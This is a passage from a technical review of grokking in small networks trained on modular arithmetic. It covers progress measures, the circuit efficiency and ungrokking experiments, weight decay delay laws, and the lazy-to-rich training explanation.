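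- The *sum of squared weights* measures the overall size of the weights, which weight decay should push down once the training loss is close to zero.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues divide the main run into three phases. They use "circuit" to mean the part of the network that carries out the generalising solution.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
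|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | near zero |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |

In the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss falls along with training loss. Deleting the key frequencies raises the loss only slightly at this stage, so the network must be fitting its training pairs without them.

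Over the next 8,000 epochs, the ordinary loss curves show no sign of change. The network still answers its training pairs correctly, but excluded loss rises, which means the network increasingly depends on the key frequencies for those answers. Restricted loss begins to fall. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly too, and Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay moves the network from one solution to the other.

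Test loss drops only after epoch 9,400. The sum of squared weights then falls sharply, and the Gini coefficients rise sharply as the other frequencies disappear from the weights. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network has formed the generalising circuit by this point, and that test accuracy jumps because weight decay removes what is left of the memorising solution.

A network can contain a working circuit and still fail on unseen pairs, because the memorising solution also contributes to the logits. That solution was never fitted to the unseen pairs, so its contribution on them is arbitrary. Suppose that for one unseen pair, the key frequencies put the right answer's logit 3 ahead of a certain wrong answer's, but the memorising solution shifts the difference by 5 towards the wrong answer. The wrong answer then wins by 2. Once the memorising solution has shrunk to half its size, it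 shifts the difference by only 2.5, and the right answer wins by 0.5, even though the circuit hasn't changed. On a training pair, both solutions favour the right answer, so training accuracy stays at 100% throughout.

### Measures chosen with hindsight

Researchers can identify the key frequencies only from the finished network, so they could not have calculated restricted loss at epoch 3,000 without first letting the run finish. Networks with different starting weights end up with different key frequencies, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose 5 frequencies out of 56.

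Restricted loss is good evidence against the circuit forming suddenly, even though the frequencies used to compute it are chosen in hindsight. That choice guarantees only that restricted loss will be low at the end, yet it begins to fall thousands of epochs before test loss does. If the circuit had formed suddenly at epoch 9,400, restricted loss would have stayed high until then.

The evidence that the circuit is complete before the jump is weaker. Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, with an inflection point just where test loss begins to drop, so the generalising solution is still improving during the jump. Excluded loss also doesn't quite fit the name "cleanup". It rises during circuit formation and then levels off, which suggests that the memorising solution has already lost much of its use on the training pairs before cleanup begins. What remains may be too weak to get those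 pairs right but strong enough to cause errors on others. The main evidence for a separate cleanup phase comes from the weights, specifically their Gini coefficients and sum of squares.

These measures don't predict when test accuracy will jump, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general criterion for predicting it. Restricted and excluded loss can't be calculated for a network that never groks, because such a network has no final set of key frequencies. The Gini coefficient can be calculated for any of these networks, but its sharp rise comes during cleanup, too late to serve as a warning.

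### Measures that do not need the key frequencies

One way around the problem is to use the Fourier structure of the solution without singling out any frequencies. Earlier work by He and colleagues had found that the phase ψ of each unit's output wave is twice the phase φ of its input wave in trained two-layer networks. Liu (2026), in *Seeking an "Effective Loss" for Grokking in Modular Addition*, turned this into a score by multiplying cos(2φ − ψ) by the squared strengths of the input and output waves, then summing the products over all units and frequencies. In a run with p = 23, the score peaked at epoch 9,400, and test accuracy passed 95% at epoch 10,400.

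Liu's own checks weaken the case for treating this as advance warning. Over the whole run, the score's correlation with test accuracy was 0.85, compared with 0.94 for the size of the weights. A version of the score that cancels out the strengths of the waves was near its maximum well before the jump. When Liu used a regression to account for the size of the weights and waves, better phase alignment went with slightly lower test accuracy. Many quantities drift steadily during training, so high correlations with test accuracy are easy to find. The peak comes from a single run. Liu also calculated correlations for six others, but all seven runs grokked, so there was no run without grokking for comparison.

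*Two Speeds of Learning* uses measures that require no assumptions about waves, so they also apply to other tasks. It divides a network just before the last weight matrix. The part before the split, the encoder, turns an input into a list of numbers called its representation. The last matrix, the readout, turns the representation into logits.

The encoder is measured by its critical dimension. The representations of all inputs are grouped by correct answer and projected onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear readout can still separate the groups at least half the time. A low critical dimension means the groups are well separated.

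The paper tracked this quantity in networks that grokked on addition modulo 113, on combining permutations of five objects, and on the parity of 3 bits out of 40. Across these networks, about 20 to 80% of its total fall on training inputs, and 5 to 50% on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. The upper end supports the idea of hidden progress, using a measure that does not depend on the Fourier analysis. But where the figure was 5%, nearly all of the improvement on test inputs came during or after the jump in accuracy, so the amount of hidden progress depends heavily on the task and the architecture.

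For the readout, the paper measures whether inputs with the same answer have similar representations. If they do, training the readout quickly moves it towards the right answers. The paper calculates this alignment separately for training and test inputs and takes the difference. The difference was typically largest after the network had fit its training data but before test accuracy began to rise, and it then shrank towards zero. In comparison runs without grokking, it was much smaller throughout. A large difference therefore accompanies the delay in generalisation, but a network that memorised its training data and never generalised would presumably also show a large, lasting difference. The paper calls its measures diagnostic and avoids the term "progress measure".

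These measures are most clearly useful in a case where the network made no useful progress before test accuracy jumped. Earlier researchers had produced a grokking-like curve on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, by enlarging the starting weights more than fourfold and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Before test accuracy rose, the critical dimension increased, and the accuracy of a fresh readout fitted to the same representations fell. The encoder was getting worse during the plateau, so a late rise in test accuracy doesn't prove that hidden progress came before it. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared.

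### Early warnings and false alarms

A signal that always comes before grokking is of little use as a warning if it also appears in networks that never grok. Two groups of experiments include such networks.

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for signs that hidden units had begun to work together. They used O-information, a quantity that compares what a group of n variables reveals jointly with what its members reveal separately:

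Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + Σ [H(variable j) − H(all except j)],

where H is the entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. For example, take two random bits and a third that indicates whether they differ. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, any two of them have 2 bits, and so do all three. This gives Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. A negative value indicates synergy, meaning that the variables reveal something together that none reveals alone. Three copies of one random bit give Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1, and a positive value indicates redundancy.

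Researchers trained networks with 250 hidden units on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the examples for training. They grouped similar units into ten clusters and searched all combinations of clusters for the highest synergy and the highest redundancy. In the networks that grokked, synergy peaked early, before test accuracy jumped. With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy then fell and rose again before the network generalised. With a weight decay of 2, the first peak led directly to generalisation.

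The failed runs had weight decay of 10 or 50, or starting weights on a different scale from those in the successful run. Synergy was lower with the excessive weight decay, and with the unsuitable starting weights it dropped quickly and never recovered. But the runs with excessive weight decay are an easy test. At their learning rate of 0.03, standard AdamW with a weight decay of 10 removes 30% of every weight at each step, and with 50 it removes 150%, which reverses the weight's sign. Such a network may not even fit its training pairs. A useful warning would have to distinguish a network that will generalise later from one that will go on memorising, which is much harder. Clauw and colleagues also set no threshold for what counts as a peak, so their results don't give a false-alarm rate. They call the findings preliminary and say that the prediction needs more models and statistical tests.

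They also tested whether synergy plays a causal role by training only the high-synergy units, with all others set to zero. With a weight decay of 2, these units grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. But the remaining units performed similarly when trained the same way, so it is unclear whether synergy caused the faster grokking.

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97, with half of each operation's table for training and three random starts per operation. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² grokked. The other two, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never did under the same settings.

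Xu's warning signal measures how curved the loss is around the network's current weights. It compares the weights reached by training for one step on a batch of examples A and then one on a batch B with those reached by taking the steps in the opposite order from the same starting point. If the gradients don't depend on the weights, both orders lead to the same result. Xu divides the distance between the two end points by the product of the lengths of a step on A and a step on B from the starting point. For example, suppose there is a single weight w = 1, the step size is 0.1, and the gradient is w for batch A and always 1 for batch B. A followed by B leads to 0.9 and then 0.8, while B followed by A leads to 0.9 and then 0.81. The signal is therefore 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 1.

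The alarm goes off when this quantity exceeds both ten times its early value and an absolute threshold of 20. In all 12 runs that grokked, the alarm went off 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. Accuracy reached that level after about 1,900 to 3,400 steps on average, depending on the operation. Xu reports a significance test for this order of events, but any quantity that grows early enough in every run would pass it.

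Curvature also rose for the operations that never grokked, to between 30 and 50 times its early value. In the runs that grokked it rose at least 513-fold, which clearly separates the two groups afterwards, but their curves overlap early in training. When Xu trained the four successful operations without weight decay, curvature grew at a comparable rate, but those networks did not generalise. Xu concludes that rising curvature indicates that the surroundings of the network's weights are changing, but does not predict whether grokking will follow.

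The alarm also doesn't reliably show how soon grokking will happen. Xu repeated the experiment at several learning rates. At the lowest, 0.00003, the alarm came 5% of the way to grokking, and at 0.003 it came 76% of the way. Someone who sees the alarm at step 1,000 therefore can't tell whether grokking is about 300 or about 19,000 steps away, unless earlier runs at the same learning rate have established the ratio.

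Pushing the weights in directions linked to high curvature did not bring grokking forward in any of 27 runs. Xu also examined the path that the attention weights took during training and found that a single direction accounted for 68 to 83% of their movement. When Xu reduced the part of the gradient outside the path's main directions by three quarters, grokking came 600 to 800 steps later. The same procedure with random directions changed the timing by less than 50 steps. Removing that part of the gradient entirely prevented grokking, but so did restricting training to equally few random directions. The result from weakening the gradient is therefore more informative, and it suggests that grokking requires movement in directions that account for little of the overall path.

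Another of Xu's signals better separates runs that grok from runs that don't. Xu took ten consecutive changes in the weights, split their movement into independent directions, and measured the gap between the second and third strongest. In the 12 runs that grokked, this gap peaked during memorisation and had shrunk by a factor of 15 to 111 by the time test accuracy jumped. In 12 matching runs without weight decay, it shrank in only one, and that network unexpectedly grokked at step 41,700. This exception suggests that the gap is related to grokking itself, but it is a single run. In the other 23 runs, the gap shrank only in networks with weight decay, so it might simply reflect weight decay. Testing the two operations that never grok despite weight decay could show which explanation is right, but Xu left them out of this comparison.

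## How weight decay favours the generalising solution

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion, whether it stores a single answer or belongs to the circle algorithm. Yet in the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, the memorising solution faded and the generalising one survived. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this difference to the generalising solution's ability to produce the same logits with smaller weights.

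### The same logits from smaller weights

A network that already answers every training pair correctly can still lower its loss by enlarging its logits. If the correct answer's logit is 3 higher than that of the only other likely answer, the loss on that pair is about 0.05, and doubling the gap to 6 reduces it to about 0.0025. Larger logits generally need larger weights, so the weights settle at a size where the benefit of enlarging the logits further balances weight decay.

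Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). If a network contains two circuits that both get the training pairs right, strengthening the more efficient one lowers the loss with a smaller increase in the norm, so training strengthens it. The other circuit is then less necessary for keeping the loss low, and weight decay shrinks it. Grokking also requires the network to learn the efficient, generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one, because otherwise it would generalise straight away.

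To check that these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues replaced the network with two fixed look-up tables, one generalising and one memorising. Both give the right answers on training inputs, but on test inputs the memorising table gives confident wrong answers while the generalising table is still right. Training adjusts only the tables' strengths, w_G for the generalising table and w_M for the memorising one. A table at strength w requires a parameter norm of P × w^(1/κ), where P is its norm at strength 1 and κ stands in for the number of layers. They set κ to 1.2, and P to 1 for the generalising table and 2 for the memorising one.

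The training loss depends only on the total w_G + w_M, so weight decay determines the split. For a given total, the squared norm

w_G^(5/3) + 4 w_M^(5/3)

is smallest when w_G is eight times w_M. The coefficient of weight decay drops out of this ratio. Stronger decay lowers both strengths but leaves the split the same. With κ above 2, the cheapest split puts everything into one table.

In the simulation, each table's strength is the product of two numbers that training adjusts separately. One starts at zero for both tables. The other starts at 0.005 for the generalising table and at 1 for the memorising one. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other number, so the generalising table's strength at first grows about 40,000 times more slowly than the memorising table's. The generalising table began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising table,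 producing the usual late fall in test loss. Test loss never fell when Varma and colleagues raised the generalising table's P from 1 to 4. When both tables learned equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss.

The simulation shows that the conditions are sufficient, but it assumes slow learning, which a full explanation would have to account for. Varma and colleagues list the cause of slow learning in real networks as an open question. One plausible reason is that the circle algorithm needs matching waves in the embedding, the MLP and the output weights, and each is of little use without the others.

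Varma and colleagues also followed both solutions through a randomly picked run at p = 113. By step 200, training accuracy was perfect and the parameter norm was at its peak. Over the next 1,300 steps the norm fell while both solutions' logits for the right answer grew, so both were becoming more efficient, possibly because training removed weights that served neither. During this time, the generalising solution's logit overtook the memorising solution's. Test loss began to fall only at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. These measurements are rough because they count as memorisation whatever part of the logits the waves don't explain, which tends to understate memorisation.

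### A critical amount of data

Whether the generalising solution has a smaller weight norm than a memorising one depends on the size of the training set. Suppose a network has fitted its training set with a small weight norm, and the experimenter adds one more pair. If the network already answers that pair correctly, it can keep the same weights. Otherwise the weights have to change, and on average the new fit has a larger norm. The circle algorithm answers every added pair correctly, so its norm stays constant as the training set grows. A memorising solution answers almost none of them correctly, so its norm rises with nearly every pair.

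With only a few training pairs, memorising them should require smaller weights than building waves. Varma and colleagues infer that there is a critical dataset size at which the two solutions are equally efficient. Weight decay favours generalising above that size and memorising below it. Since only relative efficiency matters, the critical size should not depend on how strong the weight decay is, as long as there is some.

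"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" measured the two solutions in separate networks. It trained the memorising networks on random answers and the generalising networks on large shares of the table, keeping only those generalising networks in which waves made up over 95% of the logits. As the training set grew, memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logits, and generalising networks did not. But the norm needed varied considerably between random starts, and some memorising networks needed less than some generalising ones. Random answers may also overstate the norm needed to memorise the real table, where a network can store (a, b) and (b, a) as one entry because they have the same answer.

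A more surprising prediction is that a network should lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on too little data. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table for p = 113 until they had learned it perfectly, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 of the 12,769 pairs. On small enough subsets, accuracy on the remaining pairs collapsed, sometimes to almost zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Final accuracy on the remaining pairs depended on the size of the subset and hardly at all on the strength of weight decay. Networks trained on nine other operations also ungrokked, and for most of these operations the subset size at which this happened was again independent of weight decay.

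Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency account. These networks already contained the generalising solution, so failure to find it can't explain their return to memorising. They had also seen no new or conflicting examples, the usual reason a network forgets. Training on few examples must therefore favour memorising, and the explanation is that memorising them takes smaller weights than the generalising solution does, which weight decay favours.

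Near the critical dataset size, the two solutions should be about equally strong. In theory, one solution could then take over completely, or the network could end with a mixture and get only some unseen pairs right, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly ended with partial generalisation after a delay, and one example reached a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

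One run with 1,532 training pairs, 12% of the table, reached 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then rose to 100%. Nanda and colleagues had stopped similar runs at 40,000 epochs, so their failures with 10% and 20% of the table do not show that generalisation was impossible.

The critical size also depended on the network's starting weights. Networks that began with the generalising solution still got about 70% of unseen pairs right with 800 to 1,000 training pairs. A network that started from random weights reached about the same accuracy with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds. They say their biggest limitation is the reliance on weight decay, since some networks grok without it.

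### Both solutions in one network

The experiments on efficiency mostly infer the two solutions from logits and norms. Doshi, Das and colleagues instead separated them unit by unit (*To Grok or Not to Grok*, 2023). They trained two-layer networks on modular addition and replaced some of the training answers with random ones. A network can reproduce these random answers only by memorising them.

Doshi and colleagues used the inverse participation ratio to find the generalising units, whose weights follow a wave of a single frequency. They took the Fourier transform of each unit's weights, summed the fourth powers of the component strengths and divided by the square of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1 if only one component is non-zero and 1/p if p components are equally strong.

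A network trained on half the table, with 35% of the training answers false and no weight decay, reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training and test sets. Its units fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low. When Doshi and colleagues removed units starting from the lowest ratio, accuracy on the false answers dropped, while accuracy on true answers stayed high on both sets. When they started from the highest ratio, test accuracy dropped, but the network still reproduced the false answers. The memorising and generalising solutions therefore used largely separate sets of units.

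With enough weight decay, a network first grokked and reached high accuracy on both the training and test sets. Later its training accuracy suddenly fell towards 65%, because it had begun to give the true answers to the pairs with false labels. Test accuracy stayed close to 100%. Almost all the low-ratio units had disappeared, and more units now followed waves. Very strong weight decay shrank the weights so far that the network lost its ability to memorise and to generalise.

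With clean data, a network can drop a memorised answer with little increase in training loss, because the circle algorithm gives the same answer. Here nothing else could produce the false answers, so dropping them raised the training loss, yet weight decay removed them anyway. The network without weight decay also shows that a network can generalise without removing the memorising solution, as long as the generalising solution outweighs it on unseen pairs.

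### The size of the weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had earlier explained grokking by the overall size of the weights in *Omnigrok*. They trained networks at a range of fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. Plotted against the norm, training loss is L-shaped, high for very small weights and close to zero above a certain size. Test loss is U-shaped and low only in an intermediate range. A network that starts above this range quickly fits the training data. After that, training loss barely changes with the weights, and weight decay has to bring the norm down before the network generalises.

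The L and the U also appeared for the one-layer transformer at p = 113. In an ordinary run, the transformer's weight norm rose during memorisation, peaked while the network was overfitting and fell below its starting value as the network generalised. Liu and colleagues explain why ordinary starting weights are already too large for this task. When the embeddings are well ordered, the later layers need to distinguish only about p sums, rather than learn up to p² pairs separately, so smaller weights are enough. This explanation is close to the one based on circuit efficiency, but it starts from the embeddings.

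They then reduced the transformer's starting weights to 0.8 times their usual size and held their norm constant throughout training. Training and test accuracy now rose almost together. The network still had to learn the waves, so the time needed to learn them can't alone explain the usual long delay.

Liu and colleagues also produced delayed generalisation on tasks where it doesn't normally occur, by enlarging the starting weights and cutting the training set. With 1,000 film reviews and starting weights six times the usual size, a network fitted its training data within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000. The effect was weaker than for arithmetic. They suggest that on tasks such as image recognition a network can do fairly well without learning a new representation of its inputs, whereas in modular addition it scores near chance until it has learned one.

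### The basic timescale

If weight decay has to shrink the weights first, its speed should set the delay. Let η be the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. When the gradient of the loss is negligible, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. The sum of squared weights, V, then shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ)² per step. After t steps it has fallen from V₀ to

V₁ = V₀ (1 − ηλ)^(2t).

For small ηλ, the logarithm of 1 − ηλ is close to −ηλ, which gives

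t ≈ ln(V₀/V₁) / (2ηλ).

With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, cutting the norm to a third of its value cuts V to a ninth, which takes ln 9 / 0.002, or about 1,100 steps. Halving either η or λ doubles the number of steps.

Circuit formation in Nanda and colleagues' main run had the same η and λ but took 8,000 epochs, one step each. The gap arises mainly because the gradient is not negligible. As weight decay shrinks the logits on the training pairs, the loss starts to rise, and the optimiser enlarges the weights again. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size, so it can take steps of ordinary length even when the loss and gradient are tiny. The norm therefore falls only by the amount that decay exceeds this regrowth.

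The inverse relation between delay and weight decay can hold even if the constant of proportionality is wrong. Liu and colleagues tested the relation on the transformer for p = 113 with a training fraction of 30%, and it fitted well over roughly two orders of magnitude of weight decay. Some random starts consistently took longer than others, but each one followed the relation. Together with ungrokking, this suggests that within a moderate range the strength of weight decay affects when a network generalises but has little effect on whether it eventually does. An experiment with a fixed step limit would not distinguish late generalisation from none, because a network with weak decay may reach the limit before generalising.

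### Predicting the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, turned the basic timescale into a forecast for AdamW. They measure V when training accuracy first reaches 99% and assume that test accuracy reaches 99% when V falls to a threshold V*. The predicted delay is

ln(V_mem/V*) / (2κηλ),

where V_mem is the value of V at memorisation. Here κ is a correction for rebuilding, unrelated to the κ in the look-up tables. In 39 runs of a one-layer transformer, its median was 0.24, so the weights shrank about four times more slowly than under decay alone. At that rate, the threefold fall in norm takes about 4,600 steps instead of 1,100.

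They estimated κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501 from one combination of settings at p = 97. With a learning rate η of 0.001, a decay coefficient λ of 1 and a norm of 109 at memorisation, the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps. They then used the same κ and V* to predict the delays in 26 runs with other learning rates and decay coefficients. These delays spanned a factor of 41, and the predictions were off by 17.7% on average, about as much as repeated runs with identical settings differ from one another. The average error was 18.0% across 34 runs when MLPs were included, and 23.3% across 46 runs when other moduli were added as well, but it reached 67% at p = 53.

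Most of this success comes from the factor 1/(ηλ). When Truong and colleagues related the delay to one quantity at a time, the learning rate and the weight decay each explained at least 98% of the variance, while the separation between the norms before and after grokking explained only 8%. The ratio V*/V_mem varied little between runs of the same architecture, so the experiments could hardly test the logarithm in the formula. κ also has to be measured, because the law has no derivation for it, and it ranged from about 0.18 to 0.37 across four architectures.

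Truong and colleagues tested causes more directly by intervening in training. In three runs they froze the weight norm after memorisation, and in three others they switched off weight decay. None of the six grokked, while all three unchanged runs did. Liu and colleagues had also held the norm constant and found almost no delay in generalisation, but they held it below its starting value, whereas Truong and colleagues held it at the large value reached during memorisation. The two results are compatible if a network needs a small enough norm to generalise, whether the norm starts small or has to shrink.

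A third intervention shrank all weights by 10% immediately after memorisation. By the formula, this should shorten the delay by about 14%. Three runs showed no clear change, but an effect smaller than about 30% would not have been detectable.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a similar law for an optimiser with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. A steady pull on a weight then builds up to 1 + β + β² + …, or 1/(1 − β), times its original strength. If weight decay passes through the momentum, the delay should be proportional to

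(1 − β)/(ηλ).

If the optimiser applies the decay separately, the speed-up disappears.

The derivation is exact for models whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. When such a model has more weights than training examples, many changes to the weights leave all its training answers unchanged. The loss has no gradient in those directions, so only weight decay moves the weights along them. Some of these changes alter the model's answers on unseen examples, and these produce the late improvement. In a small model of this kind, the predicted times matched those in 36 simulated runs to within 2.2%, but this agreement is mainly a check on the algebra.

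The test on a real network is more limited. Kim trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17, using 158 of the 289 pairs for training and starting weights five times the usual size. The main run reached 100% training accuracy at about step 400 and 90% test accuracy at about step 10,500. Kim then tried 27 combinations of η, λ and β, all with the same starting weights and the same split. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the time needed scaled as (1 − β)/(ηλ) to the power 1.01, almost exactly the predicted power of 1.

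Proportionality alone is weak support for the detailed theory, since any process that runs at the speed of weight decay would produce it. Late in the main run, test loss decayed at 0.00045 per step, compared with a predicted 0.0006. The part of the weights that should have driven this decay shrank several times more slowly than predicted. Kim attributes the mismatch to the network's features changing during grokking, whereas the theory treats them as fixed.

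He and colleagues describe three stages but give no formula for the delay, so their account can't be judged by percentage error. In the first stage, the network memorises its training pairs while frequencies compete within its units, in a distorted form of the competition seen when it trains on the full table. In the next two stages the network generalises, as weight decay removes leftover noise and refines the waves. The account fits the p = 113 run in which Varma and colleagues saw the generalising solution grow long before test loss fell.

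### Waiting time and abruptness

The delay laws predict how long a network takes to generalise, but they don't explain why its accuracy then jumps. In the law for AdamW, V falls by roughly the same proportion at every step, and nothing in the formula changes when V passes V*. Truong and colleagues take the value of V* from runs in which they had already seen accuracy rise.

A smaller norm can't change an answer by itself. In a network without constant terms, shrinking all weights by the same factor shrinks all logits together, so the highest one stays the highest. Truong and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the weights must also change direction. In the runs that grokked, the weights had turned by about 47° from their direction at memorisation when test accuracy rose. In the six runs with a frozen norm or no weight decay, they turned by only about 12°. But the angle also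 grows gradually, so the second condition doesn't produce a jump either. Kim says that explaining the jump would require an argument about how far the logits of right answers exceed those of wrong ones, which the theory does not include.

The efficiency account comes closer to explaining the steep rise in accuracy because it involves two competing solutions. Strength shifts smoothly from the memorising solution to the generalising one, but accuracy rises steeply if the generalising solution starts to outweigh the other at a similar ratio of strengths on most unseen pairs. Varma and colleagues also assume that there are no partially generalising solutions of intermediate efficiency, since a network could pass through these and improve in stages. The long plateaus in their semi-grokking runs may be such stages. Varma and colleagues suspect that each new rise came from a more efficient generalising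 circuit that had taken longer to learn.

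## Late generalisation as a change of features, with and without weight decay

In the best-known grokking run, Power and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97 with no weight decay to shrink its memorising solution, and it still generalised. Nanda and colleagues found that their network, trained on addition modulo 113, did not grok without weight decay, and concluded that grokking needs weight decay or some other regularisation.

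### Two runs without weight decay

The two runs differed in much more than the task:

| | Run that grokked | Run that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Task | division modulo 97 | addition modulo 113 |
| Training fraction | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer layers | 2 | 1 |
| Pairs used per step | at most 512 | the whole training set |
| Limit on training | 1,000,000 steps | 40,000 steps |

The length of training could explain the difference by itself. In the division run, test accuracy barely rose before step 100,000, so stopping at step 40,000 would have made the run look like a failure. The smaller training fraction probably also lengthens the delay, since delays rose steeply near 30% in the S₅ experiments. Small random batches add noise to the training steps, and noise helped on S₅ too. But Power and colleagues saw some generalisation on S₅ even without noise or weight decay when the training fraction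 was high.

A variant of excluded loss rises when a network comes to depend on the waves. It did not rise in Nanda and colleagues' run without weight decay, so they infer that the generalising circuit had not begun to form. This is one piece of evidence that the network was not just slow to generalise, but it covers only a limited period of training.

Nanda and colleagues' conclusion also concerns regularisation in general, because they found that dropout can replace weight decay. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each step, and all three random starts grokked at dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values never produced grokking. They speculate that dropout and weight decay both make a network spread its computation over many units, which suits the circle algorithm, while the absolute-value penalty concentrates it in a few.

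Later experiments show that late generalisation does not always require regularisation. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on addition modulo 23, without weight decay. They used plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, and a squared loss, which penalises the squared distance of each logit from its target (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others). Test loss fell late, and the weight norm grew during training instead of shrinking.

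The training fraction was 90%, so the test set had only 53 pairs, most of them training pairs with the two numbers swapped. The run is therefore a weak test of whether the network had learned addition, but a better counterexample to the view that the norm has to fall. Varma and colleagues had already conceded that their efficiency account covers only networks with weight decay, so the result limits the account's scope but does not refute it.

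### Fitting the data with fixed features

Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits its training data with nearly unchanged features and only later learns new ones. A model with one weight, w, shows how a network can fit data while barely changing its features. Suppose the model's output is w² − w₀², where w₀ is the starting value of w. The output starts at zero, and the target is 1. If w₀ = 100, the weight only has to reach 100.005. The slope of the output with respect to the weight goes from 200 to 200.01, so the output stays almost linear in the weight throughout training. If w₀ = 1, the weight has to reach 1.41, and the slope increases by 41%.

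For a whole network with weights w and starting weights w₀, the straight-line approximation is

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f(w₀, x) is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight. While the approximation holds, these slopes act as fixed features of the input x, and training only finds a combination of them. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training. The kernel in question, the neural tangent kernel, measures the similarity of two inputs by

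K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′).

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on x′ changes the network's output for x. It is computed from the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. In feature learning, or rich training, these slopes change, and so does the kernel's measure of which inputs are alike.

### Why fixed features fail at modular addition

A network that receives numbers as arbitrary symbols starts with features that treat all symbols alike. Under these features, two input pairs are similar if they share a number, and equally so whether their other numbers are 3 and 4 or 3 and 90. The training pairs most similar to an unseen pair (a, b) are therefore those with the same a or the same b. These pairs all have a different answer from (a, b), because changing only one of two numbers changes their sum.

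Those neighbours are therefore useful only for ruling out answers. At p = 113 and a training fraction of 30%, a given wrong answer has a 30% chance of appearing among the training pairs that start with a, and the same chance among those that end with b. It has a 49% chance of appearing in neither group, so about 55 of the 112 wrong answers remain possible.

This reasoning is only a rough guide, but in *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a similar limit. Their theorem covers permutation-equivariant models, for which renaming the symbols in the training data renames them in the same way in the predictions. In the kernel regime, no such model can achieve a small error over the whole table unless it is trained on at least a constant fraction of the table. The number of training pairs it needs therefore grows like p².

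Mohamadi and colleagues prove a contrasting result for two-layer networks whose units square their inputs. If such a network fits its training data completely and its largest weight stays below a bound, it generalises from substantially fewer pairs. Such networks exist, and gradient descent finds them when training includes a small penalty on the largest weight. That penalty differs from weight decay, so the theorem does not directly cover the usual experiment. A result about how the required number of pairs grows with p also does not show by itself that 30% of the pairs is too few at p = 113. In further experiments, their networks and simple transformers left the kernel regime only after they had overfitted.

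### What sets the delay

If grokking comes from a late exit from the kernel regime, anything that makes a network lazier should lengthen the delay. Kumar and colleagues subtracted the network's initial output from its current output and multiplied the result by a factor α. A larger α makes the network lazier because smaller changes in the weights can then fit the data. In the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, changing α alone could lengthen the delay or remove it, and almost no delay remained at α = 0.15.

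Varying the same factor, α, separates the effect of laziness from that of large starting weights. Liu and colleagues had induced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights. Kumar and colleagues kept the enlarged weights and reduced α, and the delay disappeared. This suggests that large starting weights delay generalisation by making the network lazy, and that they are only one way to make it lazy. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) lists other ways to make a network less lazy, such as enlarging the targets or shrinking the inputs.

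*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) varied the size of the starting weights on modular addition and found a gradual change from steady learning to grokking. It counts a run as grokking if the network takes longer to generalise after fitting the training data than it took to fit them. By that definition, grokking set in at about 0.4 times the usual size, so ordinary starting weights were well inside the grokking range.

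Weight decay fits this account because it pushes a network out of the kernel regime. Lazy training requires the weights to move together in ways that leave the features unchanged, and shrinking all the weights disrupts this. In the transformer with α = 0.5, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay in generalisation. With weight decay kept at 5, raising α to 1.4 brought the delay back.

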